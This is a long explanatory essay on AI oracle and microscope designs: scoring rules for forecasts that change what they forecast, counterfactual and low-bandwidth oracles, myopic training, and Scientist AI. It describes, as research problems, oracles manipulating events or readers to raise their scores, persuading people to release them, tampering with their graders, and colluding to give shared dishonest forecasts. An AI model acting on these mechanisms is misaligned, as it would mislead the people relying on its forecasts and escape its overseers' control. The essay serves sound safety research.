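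Gwern expected people to reach the same conclusion without asking. Users want to reach their destination, and the best route is only a means to that. Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as machines get faster. Suppose a program spends nine minutes on a problem and a person then checks the result for one minute. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 65 seconds, 60 of them spent on the check. Removing the check would then make the job another twelve times faster, whereas at the start it would have saved only a tenth of the time. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second, a company that insists on human approval would be at a severe disadvantage.

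The check may also become less useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer did most of the playing, and from around 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's less familiar argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1 by testing whether numbers lie above or below it. Testing random numbers takes on the order of a thousand tries to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because each test halves the range. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a real example. It first learned to predict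 moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

The economic argument seems stronger to me than the argument about intelligence.

Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. A network can do that without trying to change anything in the world. A person can also choose a predictor's training data carefully, which gives the predictor some of the same advantage.

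### Byrnes's defence of oracles

Byrnes granted that agents would be more capable, but argued that research on oracles was still worthwhile. He assumed for the sake of argument that researchers could build safe oracles. If one were too weak, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. And since there will probably always be a more powerful and less safe design, he thought society would have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought it might as well stop at oracles, which could already speed up technological progress and help people think more clearly.

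He even thought that stopping there would make agreement easier. A disloyal employee might need only small changes to turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one, whereas converting an oracle would probably take more work. Inspectors could also more easily check a rule that the most general systems may only put pixels on a screen than a rule limiting an agent's impact.

Commenters replied that keeping a person technically in charge may make little practical difference, and that companies would insist their upgraded systems were still too narrow for the rule to cover. Byrnes conceded that his comparison would not matter if neither kind of agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

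His point about the technical barrier has weakened the most, because a fairly short program can execute the commands a language model writes and return the results to it. The simple rule is still attractive, but it would now require companies to give up products they already sell.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives much the same commercial explanation as Gwern: companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also claims that training on harder problems tends to make models more driven, whether or not engineers want this. If so, disconnecting a model from its tools would not reduce it to a system that only answers questions, because some of its agency would come from training.

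Some AI systems have moved well beyond answering questions to acting. According to an account Mo Putera shared in 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, closely following Andrew Wiles's original. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 5,000 a second, so no person could have approved each step. Instead, the finished proof was verified by Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The agents ran on a general-purpose model for internal research, so the example is a poor guide to everyday products, and few other fields have such a reliable checker. But it fits Ofer's view that the same model can do very different jobs depending on what people build around it.

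### What a microscope still needs

Choosing a microscope over an oracle removes some risks of deployment, because the model no longer gives answers that millions of people act on or that programs execute. This choice does nothing about risks that arise in training. Ofer therefore concluded, in a comment on evhub's post, that people should make microscopes only with safe training procedures, rather than train an arbitrarily capable model and count on inspection to make it harmless.

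Byrnes agreed that this was a problem and considered it an open question whether a safe procedure exists. He half-jokingly described burying a computer in an underground bunker and training a model there under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. After training, people would cut the power, dig up the computer and inspect the model. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious system with the wrong goals could have left manipulative traps on its hard drive for them to find. Hubinger thought learning from unlabelled data seemed much safer than reinforcement learning, but agreed that concerns remained.

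The bunker story assumes that training on prediction can produce a system with ambitions, and Byrnes offered no evidence that it does. But if it can, the danger exists before anyone has asked the model a question or looked inside it, so developers would want to inspect the model during training as well as afterwards. Olah's team was working on a method for this called model diffing, which evhub describes as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. It could show how a model changes between stages of training, and would be as useful for an oracle as for a microscope. If developers found something alarming, they would do better to stop the run than to train the model until the warning disappeared, since further training might only hide the problem.

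## The view that incentives for answers are needed and can be made safe

Some researchers accept that developers must reward an oracle for good answers, and focus on designing the reward. In *Thinking inside the box*, an early example of this work, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, confining it physically and programming it to only answer questions. They also warned that it could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people it talks to. According to LessWrong, they cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems with full freedom to act.

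Luke Muehlhauser is more pessimistic in his taxonomy of oracles, which is also summarised on LessWrong. An oracle with goals can affect the world through its answers alone, so on this view it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could specify such goals could build a safe agent and would not need the oracle. Rewarding accuracy is an attempt to avoid this problem, because developers can measure accuracy without first specifying everything people value.

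### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Proper scoring rules, which seem the obvious reward, guarantee honesty only when the forecast cannot change the event, and people react to forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation, where a forecast of rising prices changes how consumers behave, which changes prices. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020.

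People who worried about oracles already knew of the problem. Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, from October 2019, imagines someone designing a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. Some readers doubted that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. That depends on how the machine learns, but a proper scoring rule can reward such prophecies.

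Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors read the forecast. If the oracle reports a probability q, the real chance of failure becomes

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If the oracle forecasts zero, the bank still has a 10% chance of failing, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.8 points. A self-consistent forecast q is still correct after people react to it, so q must equal 0.1 + 0.8q. The only solution is 0.5. If the oracle reports 0.5, the bank fails half the time and the expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

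For any other report, the expected score is f(q) ln q + (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q):

| Reported chance | Real chance after the report | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.40 | 0.420 | −0.681 |
| 0.20 | 0.260 | −0.584 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | −0.501 |
| 0.04 | 0.132 | −0.460 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | −0.506 |

The best report is about 0.037, so 0.04 is nearly optimal. The real chance is then 0.132, more than three times what the oracle reported. The honest answer scores worse than the answers just above and below it.

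By making failure less likely, the oracle has made the event easier to predict. An honest forecaster facing a fixed chance of 0.132 would expect a score of −0.390, which is 0.303 better than −0.693. The oracle loses 0.070 of this because its report is wrong, which leaves the gain of 0.233. It can't avoid this loss by reporting 0.132, because the real chance would then rise to about 0.206. The scoring rule therefore rewards the oracle for accepting some inaccuracy in exchange for influence.

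This manipulation makes the bank safer, which depositors might welcome, but the score does not favour that outcome. The example is symmetric, so a report of 0.96 has exactly the same expected score, yet it raises the chance of failure to 0.868. The distortion is larger under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Its penalty for false certainty is limited, so the best reports are 0 and 1.

### How far a better scoring rule can help

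The problem in the bank example is general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, allowed the influence f to take almost any form. For every strictly proper rule, they found cases where a unique self-consistent answer exists but another report scores higher. They also proved that when f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. To be self-consistent, it would have to lie exactly where a small change in the report brings no gain from influence, which has probability zero.

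They also bounded the error. For the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score, a yes-or-no forecast can be wrong by at most half the slope of f, so a slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 25 percentage points. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated influences, the best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the real probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent answer. These results come from toy worlds, but they suggest the distortion can be large enough to matter.

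Yes-or-no questions have a partial remedy. If the principal (the person asking) knows a limit on how strongly a forecast can influence the event, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to the truth as they want. But the stakes under such a rule grow exponentially across the range of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and they proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

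*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also studies yes-or-no forecasts, but adds audits to the model. It constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that setting.

Even perfect self-consistency may not be enough. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the answers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The logarithmic score is −0.325 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and −0.673 at 0.6. An oracle that chose only among these three answers would still have reason to avoid 0.6, and no reason to prefer 0.1, where a run is unlikely, to 0.9, where it is likely. The scoring rules that work for yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because they favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer.

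There may also be no self-consistent answer. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid-19 example. Policy makers impose social distancing, which always works, if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

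Where a correct answer exists, Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding accuracy alone. A forecast's expected score depends on how predictable the event is and how far the report is from the true probability. They would estimate the second part from observed outcomes and reward the forecaster for making it small. In the original bank example, the penalty would be 0.070 for a report of 0.04 and zero for 0.5, so the forecaster would gain nothing by influencing the outcome. But the principal needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast to make the estimate. A city could do this for traffic over many similar mornings, but not for a single war or election. If several answers were self-consistent, they would also all receive the same score.

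### Why the training procedure matters

All of this assumes that the oracle chooses its report based partly on how the report will affect the event. Developers could instead publish a forecast, record what happens, train on the result as if it did not depend on the forecast, and publish the new forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.04 would move to 0.132, then to about 0.206, and reach roughly 0.45 after ten rounds. Each update trains the oracle toward the last observed chance, so no step rewards it for changing that chance. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to self-consistent answers under suitable conditions.

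The starting point can still matter a great deal. In the example with three answers, a first forecast of 0.55 would gradually fall to 0.1, while one of 0.65 would rise to 0.9. A bank run that nobody aimed for would hurt depositors as much as a deliberate one.

Hudson lists four ways in which a model might learn to exploit its influence even if developers never train it on the effects of its predictions. It might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Selection among competing models might favour those that influence events, as it did in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. A model trained on historical data might behave differently if it can detect that people will read its predictions. Finally, developers might build powerful models with something other than gradient descent. None of these is inevitable, so the readers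 who doubted that Predict-O-Matic would manipulate anyone had a point, but their argument depends on how the model is trained.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from much more pessimistic assumptions. It treats the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, which would bring it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle in this model always gives such an answer, whatever the question.

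Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the temptation, but it would also remove any reason to answer well. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets around this with a lottery:

1. Somebody asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs a number o, which nobody can see yet.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and people never see the answer. An automated system waits until F is known, compares it with o and rewards the oracle.
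4. Otherwise, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down at once. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next, so manipulating them gains the oracle nothing. It can only affect its reward in the erased episodes, and there its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o. It has to produce its answer before the lottery, so people receive that same forecast in all the other episodes.

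Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people did read it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in the episodes where the forecast was erased before anyone read it, but not in the others. For a company that would make 6 if left alone, the trained oracle forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the forecast. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true when read, was 10.5. The oracle correctly predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which is not the situation its users are in.

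A forecast of what would happen if no one acted on it is sometimes what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to know what will go wrong unless they act, so that they can prevent it. But this kind of forecast would badly serve an investor who wants to know next month's price in a market where everyone reads the same oracle.

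The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if 1% of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand graded answers. An erased answer might have been the warning of an epidemic, but nobody is allowed to read it or put the same question to another oracle. If people did ask another oracle, the first could anticipate this and forecast a world influenced by the second oracle's answer. Separate organisations would also have to coordinate their lotteries, because erasing one oracle's answer does little if everyone reads a rival's.

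The automated system must also be able to grade the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is only useful if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs. A counterfactual oracle therefore can't help with questions whose answers need human judgement, and questions about the distant future would take too long to grade. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with. People would never lose an answer, but the safety argument would depend more heavily on that model.

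### Where the incentive sits in a diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) helps show what the erasures achieve. In a causal influence diagram, squares represent a system's decisions, diamonds represent what it receives reward for, and arrows show what affects what. A system can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its reward.

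In ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known correct answers, the diagram is roughly

answer → reward ← correct label

The answer affects the reward only through the comparison with the label. No arrow runs from the answer to the label, so there is nothing in the world to influence. For a public forecast, the label depends on what happens after people read the answer, and a new path appears:

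answer → state of the world → reward

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of an oracle that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the oracle would then receive full marks.

For the counterfactual oracle, they draw two copies of the world. In the actual one, people read the answer and react. In the other, nobody does, and only this copy has an arrow to the reward:

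answer → actual world

answer → reward ← world where nobody reads the answer

The answer still changes the actual world, but that path ends before it reaches the reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) developed the general method for identifying what a system could have an incentive to observe or control. The method depends on drawing the diagram's causal arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram that leaves out a real causal link can miss an incentive to control something.

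That warning applies to the automated grader, which is a physical computer, yet the diagram has no arrow from the oracle's answer to the grader's workings. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the grader. A program that only subtracts one stored number from another is much harder to manipulate than a person reading persuasive prose, but this falls somewhat short of the guarantee they wanted against an arbitrarily intelligent system.

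### The comparison with supervised learning

Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the counterfactual oracle in more familiar terms. "Online" means that training continues while people use the system. An erasure means that the current question has been randomly selected for training. The oracle learns from the outcomes of the selected questions, and people use its answers to the rest.

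The random selection lets developers train a forecaster on current questions. They could instead use old data, where its answers cannot affect the labels, but old data become less relevant as the world changes. Paul Christiano had earlier proposed something similar for systems that imitate people. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes turning a random subset of live cases into training data, chosen only after the system has handled them. The training cases therefore resemble the other live cases, and the system cannot tell in advance which cases will be graded and behave well only on those.

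In the diagrams, a language model in pretraining has no path to a higher score that runs through the world. Training on users' ratings creates one, because the model can raise its score by influencing the people who read its answers. Rewarding calibrated answers would also leave such a path open if people read the forecast before the event happened, because their reactions could affect the outcome.

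Wei Dai thought that Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe. The designs removed a reward for manipulation, but they didn't determine what goal the model would learn. One model might try to make its answer match the outcome, while another might try to make the grader record a perfect score. The two would behave identically until one of them had a chance to tamper with the grader, so nobody could tell them apart by their training scores.

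### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but severely limits what each answer can contain. The developers write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no. Alternatively, the developers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

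The reward can depend on anything that happens before the episode ends. Suppose the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the coming week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and then rank the companies by their actual performance. If r(o) is the rank of the oracle's choice, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the next earns 0.75, and so on down to 0. The episode then ends, and the oracle must not care about rewards in later episodes. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

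This design handles some questions that the counterfactual oracle cannot, because people can judge the result themselves. For instance, to find out which of several research projects is most promising, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, and the oracle might even work out what they are looking for without being told. It could presumably still exploit their prejudices by picking the project most likely to impress them, but choosing from a short list limits the damage it could do.

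The list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by choosing it.

The main drawback is how little information the oracle can give. It cannot explain a proof, design a drug or propose an option its developers forgot to list. Combining several oracles helps only if people can check each partial answer before asking for the next. Suppose an oracle can safely give at most five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply five bits each. If nobody can grade either half without the other, the oracles could each deliver half of a dangerous message and share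 the reward for their release.

### Forecasts for making decisions

People often consult a forecaster to choose between actions, so they can ask what would happen under each one. The Covid-19 example had no correct forecast, but it has two correct conditional forecasts: many cases without social distancing, and few with it. Policy makers can read both without making either false. According to Boeken and colleagues, this requires that the forecast have no further effect on the outcome once the action is fixed. If forecasters know only which things affect which, and not how, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. Boeken and colleagues cite the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures under different levels of pollution.

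Conditional forecasts create another opportunity for manipulation, because the forecaster can influence which action people take. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which can be put in medical terms. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. A hospital asks an oracle about both, uses whichever has the better forecast, and rewards the oracle with that forecast's logarithmic score.

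If the oracle forecasts honestly, the hospital chooses A and the oracle's expected score is −0.693. If it forecasts that A cures only 20%, the hospital chooses B. The oracle's forecast for B is accurate, and since the outcome of B is easier to predict, the oracle's expected score rises to −0.562. The hospital never tries A, so it doesn't discover the false forecast, and a review of the oracle's record would find that every forecast the hospital had tested was correct.

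Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the forecaster reports honestly on the best action and that the decision maker chooses it.

Chen and colleagues (2011) avoid this result by making the decision partly random. Suppose the hospital uses the treatment with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It then divides each score by the probability of the treatment it used, so a score for the rare choice is multiplied by 100. In expectation, the forecasts for A and B count equally, whichever one the hospital prefers, and the oracle gains nothing by steering the decision. But the hospital has to give some patients the treatment with the worse forecast. For other decisions, the alternative might be catastrophic, and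 few people would keep a promise to choose it occasionally. Making its probability very small doesn't help much in machine learning, because training would then take enormous amounts of data to include enough of the rare cases.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) would reward the oracle in proportion to how good the outcome is. If the reward is 1 for each cure, the oracle expects 0.5 for recommending A and only 0.25 for recommending B. This gives it a reason to recommend the better treatment, but it would get the same reward for claiming that A has a 90% cure rate as for reporting the true 50%. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that the oracle can't gain by recommending a worse one. With a bonus of at most 0.2, based on the Brier score, the expected reward is 0.65 for an honest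 oracle, 0.618 for one that exaggerates A's cure rate, and about 0.413 for one that steers the hospital to B.

These numbers hold only if the hospital values nothing but cures and can quantify them. For most important decisions, people would have to specify what they value, which is the difficulty that rewarding accuracy was meant to avoid. Rewarding the oracle for good outcomes also gives it a reason to bring them about by whatever means its answers allow, so in effect it has an agent's incentives.

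### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's solution keeps the reward for accuracy but uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If the chosen action is easy to predict, every score rises by the same amount, so the rewards don't change. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

The hospital also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and then chooses the better treatment. If one predictor is honest and the other understates A's cure rate as 20%, the hospital believes the honest one and chooses A. The dishonest predictor's expected score for A is −0.916, against −0.693 for the honest one, so it loses 0.223 and its rival gains the same amount. If both understate A's cure rate in this way, the hospital chooses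 B and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.223 by reporting A's true cure rate. If one predictor overstates B's cure rate as 60%, the hospital chooses B, but that predictor loses about 0.253 to its honest rival.

In equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the hospital therefore chooses A and both predictors report A's cure rate truthfully. Hudson proved this for any number of actions and outcomes. He also proved that only zero-sum scoring can achieve it, at least among rules that favour no particular outcome, and inferred that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable because the predictors aren't scored on them. Choosing partly at random can improve these forecasts, and the hospital can limit the random choices to treatments it would be willing to use.

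The list of actions also needs enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks only about restaurants. The oracle could still affect the meal by predicting that the professor won't enjoy it, so that the professor orders something cheap. Asking about every dish at every restaurant would remove this influence but make the list huge. Hudson shows that repeatedly dividing the options in half preserves the incentives, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand options.

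Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained the models on the effects of their predictions, to make the incentive to manipulate as strong as possible. Models with an ordinary objective became more accurate about the action taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions first improved and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. The method also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than removing the reward for influence.

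The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which no real forecaster does. In the experiments, Hudson made the forecasts differ by randomly disabling parts of the same model, and this did no harm, but two models with different training data could disagree far more. The method also relies on each predictor trying to outscore the other. If two predictors give the same dishonest forecast, both score zero, exactly as they would if both were honest. Copies of one model that shared some further goal could therefore keep giving dishonest forecasts without lowering their scores or being detected from them.

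## The view that answers must not be selected for their effects

Better scoring rules limit what an oracle can gain by influencing events. Steven Byrnes thought microscope AI was safe because it does not consider its influence at all. A system that never works out how readers will react cannot choose words to manipulate them.

Byrnes thought that every agent has to predict the effects of its own outputs, because even a robot vacuum has to predict what its motors will do. Oracles can do this too, and the one Yudkowsky had in mind does, because it chooses the answer that will bring its user's beliefs closest to reality. But Byrnes saw no reason in principle why a system with a sophisticated world model would have to apply that model to its own answers. This is why he wanted developers to build the interface separately from training. He hoped the interface would eventually display causes and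 effects as well as the concepts a model has learned, and perhaps let people search for a chain of causes leading to a result they want. Such a search is a kind of planning, although people would choose the result and decide whether to act.

Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia". A myopic system does as well as it can on the task in front of it and gives no weight to anything that happens later. It can still know about its effects. For example, a myopic forecaster might know that its forecast will start a bank run but have no reason to want or avoid it.

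Scientist AI relies on this difference between predicting an effect and aiming for it. Bengio and colleagues let their predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, provided that training never selects it for those effects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues justify such forecasts in *The Scientist AI* by arguing that a system that ignored its own influence would risk systematic errors wherever people react to its reports.

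### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

Training a system only on immediate results is the obvious way to make it myopic. Krueger and colleagues showed, in their experiment with two random quantities, that an outer loop that selects among learners can undo this. Their other experiments suggest that the failure is harder to avoid than it first appears.

In one of them, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players cooperate or defect, against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

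| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next reward by a full point. Over many rounds, always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −1/2. The experimenters made the learning algorithm count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. With a simple algorithm and no outer loop, it nearly always did. When the experimenters added population-based training as an outer loop to select among many such agents, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more likely.

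This happened even when the outer loop selected after every round, and so had the same short horizon as the agents. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection copies cooperating agents because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. They tested this explanation with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward for each move, using no outer loop and giving no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, although defecting would earn more in any given round. So even without an outer loop, an agent may fail to be short-sighted if it learns from situations it has created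 itself.

Their remedy, "context swapping", rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up immediate reward leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round.

The remedy did not work well in a richer simulation of a news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users came back more often if the service showed them things they liked. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so the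 results don't show how strong the effects are on real news sites. But the results are a reason not to trust a safeguard just because it worked with weak learners or in a simpler problem.

Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict the whole training process. The loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not reward a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The researchers also fix the dataset before training begins so that, unlike in the Q-learning case, the predictor's own behaviour never produces the data it learns from in that run.

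### What the predictor estimates

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, preferences about outcomes, and the range of actions available to a system. They want to keep the intelligence, leave out the preferences and restrict the actions. Their design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors are developing the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

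The right output, by their standard, is the Bayesian posterior. An ideal reasoner would start with a broad range of theories, give simple ones more weight, and then shift weight towards those that explain the data best. Its probability for a statement y in a context x is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and D_n is a dataset of n records. No computer can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so the trained predictor, Q, only approximates it. The target depends on the prior and the data, and it stays the same whatever people would do with the answer.

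Bengio and colleagues call this honest, in a sense that allows for mistakes. A posterior based on poor data can be wrong, but the answer it gives isn't distorted to achieve a goal.

### "Someone claimed X"

Most training text consists of things people said, which may be false or serve the speaker's purposes. Before training, Scientist AI's developers would therefore convert each piece of data into one of two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven results would become factual statements. Everything else would become a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become "Somebody wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the original claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with such claims, the predictor would learn more about the people making them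 without having to treat the claims as true.

A small calculation shows why the source matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working, and its manufacturer announces that it works. Manufacturers make this announcement for 95% of drugs that work and for 80% of those that don't. The probability that the drug works is now

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

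The announcement hardly changes the probability that the drug works. If the same sentence came from an independent trial that reports success for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of drugs that don't, the probability would rise to about 0.87.

But the data may never state, as a fact, whether the drug works. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues train a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could help explain a record. Whenever somebody claims X, the proposals must include "X is true". The predictor assigns probabilities to the proposals and uses them to predict the record. In the example, it would give the manufacturer's announcement a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.845. This sum includes its estimate of the probability that the drug works, so training can adjust that estimate without anyone observing whether it does. The same estimate must also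 fit trial results, patients' records and rival companies' statements, so a wrong estimate should cause errors in predicting those.

The Explainer can also help answer questions by proposing several sets of intermediate statements. The predictor judges each set, and the system averages the results. Similarly, a mathematician may become more confident in a conjecture after seeing a sketch of a proof. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call this component the generator, think it could safely produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on the predictor.

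Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model because they think models trained to imitate human text plausibly learn to imitate human drives too. Like Ofer, they think the risk can begin in training.

### Forecasting the effect of an answer

When a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, the system asks the predictor a series of hypothetical questions. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8q once depositors read a forecast of q. The system might ask how likely the bank would be to fail if a forecast of 0.04 were released. The correct answer is 0.132. For a forecast of 0.5, the correct answer is 0.5. Training rewards the predictor for answering each question correctly, regardless of which forecast would be best for the bank or easiest to score well on.

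Bengio and colleagues write such a question as

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

where Q̃ is the answer that the system releases. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that somebody sets a value from outside. This differs from learning that a forecast was high. A high forecast from a good forecaster is evidence that the bank was already in trouble, whereas a forecast set by hand reveals nothing about the bank's past and can only affect its future.

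A surrounding program, the Scaffold, then decides what to release. It looks for a self-consistent answer, which for this bank is 0.5. If there are several, it can choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, so in the newspaper example it could pick 0.1 over 0.9. If there are none, it can choose an answer that is as close to self-consistent as possible. Somebody still has to decide which outcome is preferable, but that decision is now part of a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

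The difficult part is training the predictor to answer the hypothetical questions well. People release only one forecast for each event, so the data can't show what a different forecast would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of self-affecting forecasts and adding the results to the dataset. But such cases are very different from a real bank run, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating these hypotheticals accurately is an open problem.

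Selection can also return over a longer period. The outcomes of released forecasts may enter a later predictor's dataset as ordinary observations. That alone does not reward any predictor for causing them. But an organisation that kept using the predictors whose forecasts came true and discarded the rest would be running the same kind of outer loop as Krueger and colleagues did. The rules for Scientist AI forbid developers to choose versions this way, but it would be harder to stop customers from choosing between competing products by their track records.

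### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of some harmful event H with the answer and without it. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as large. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

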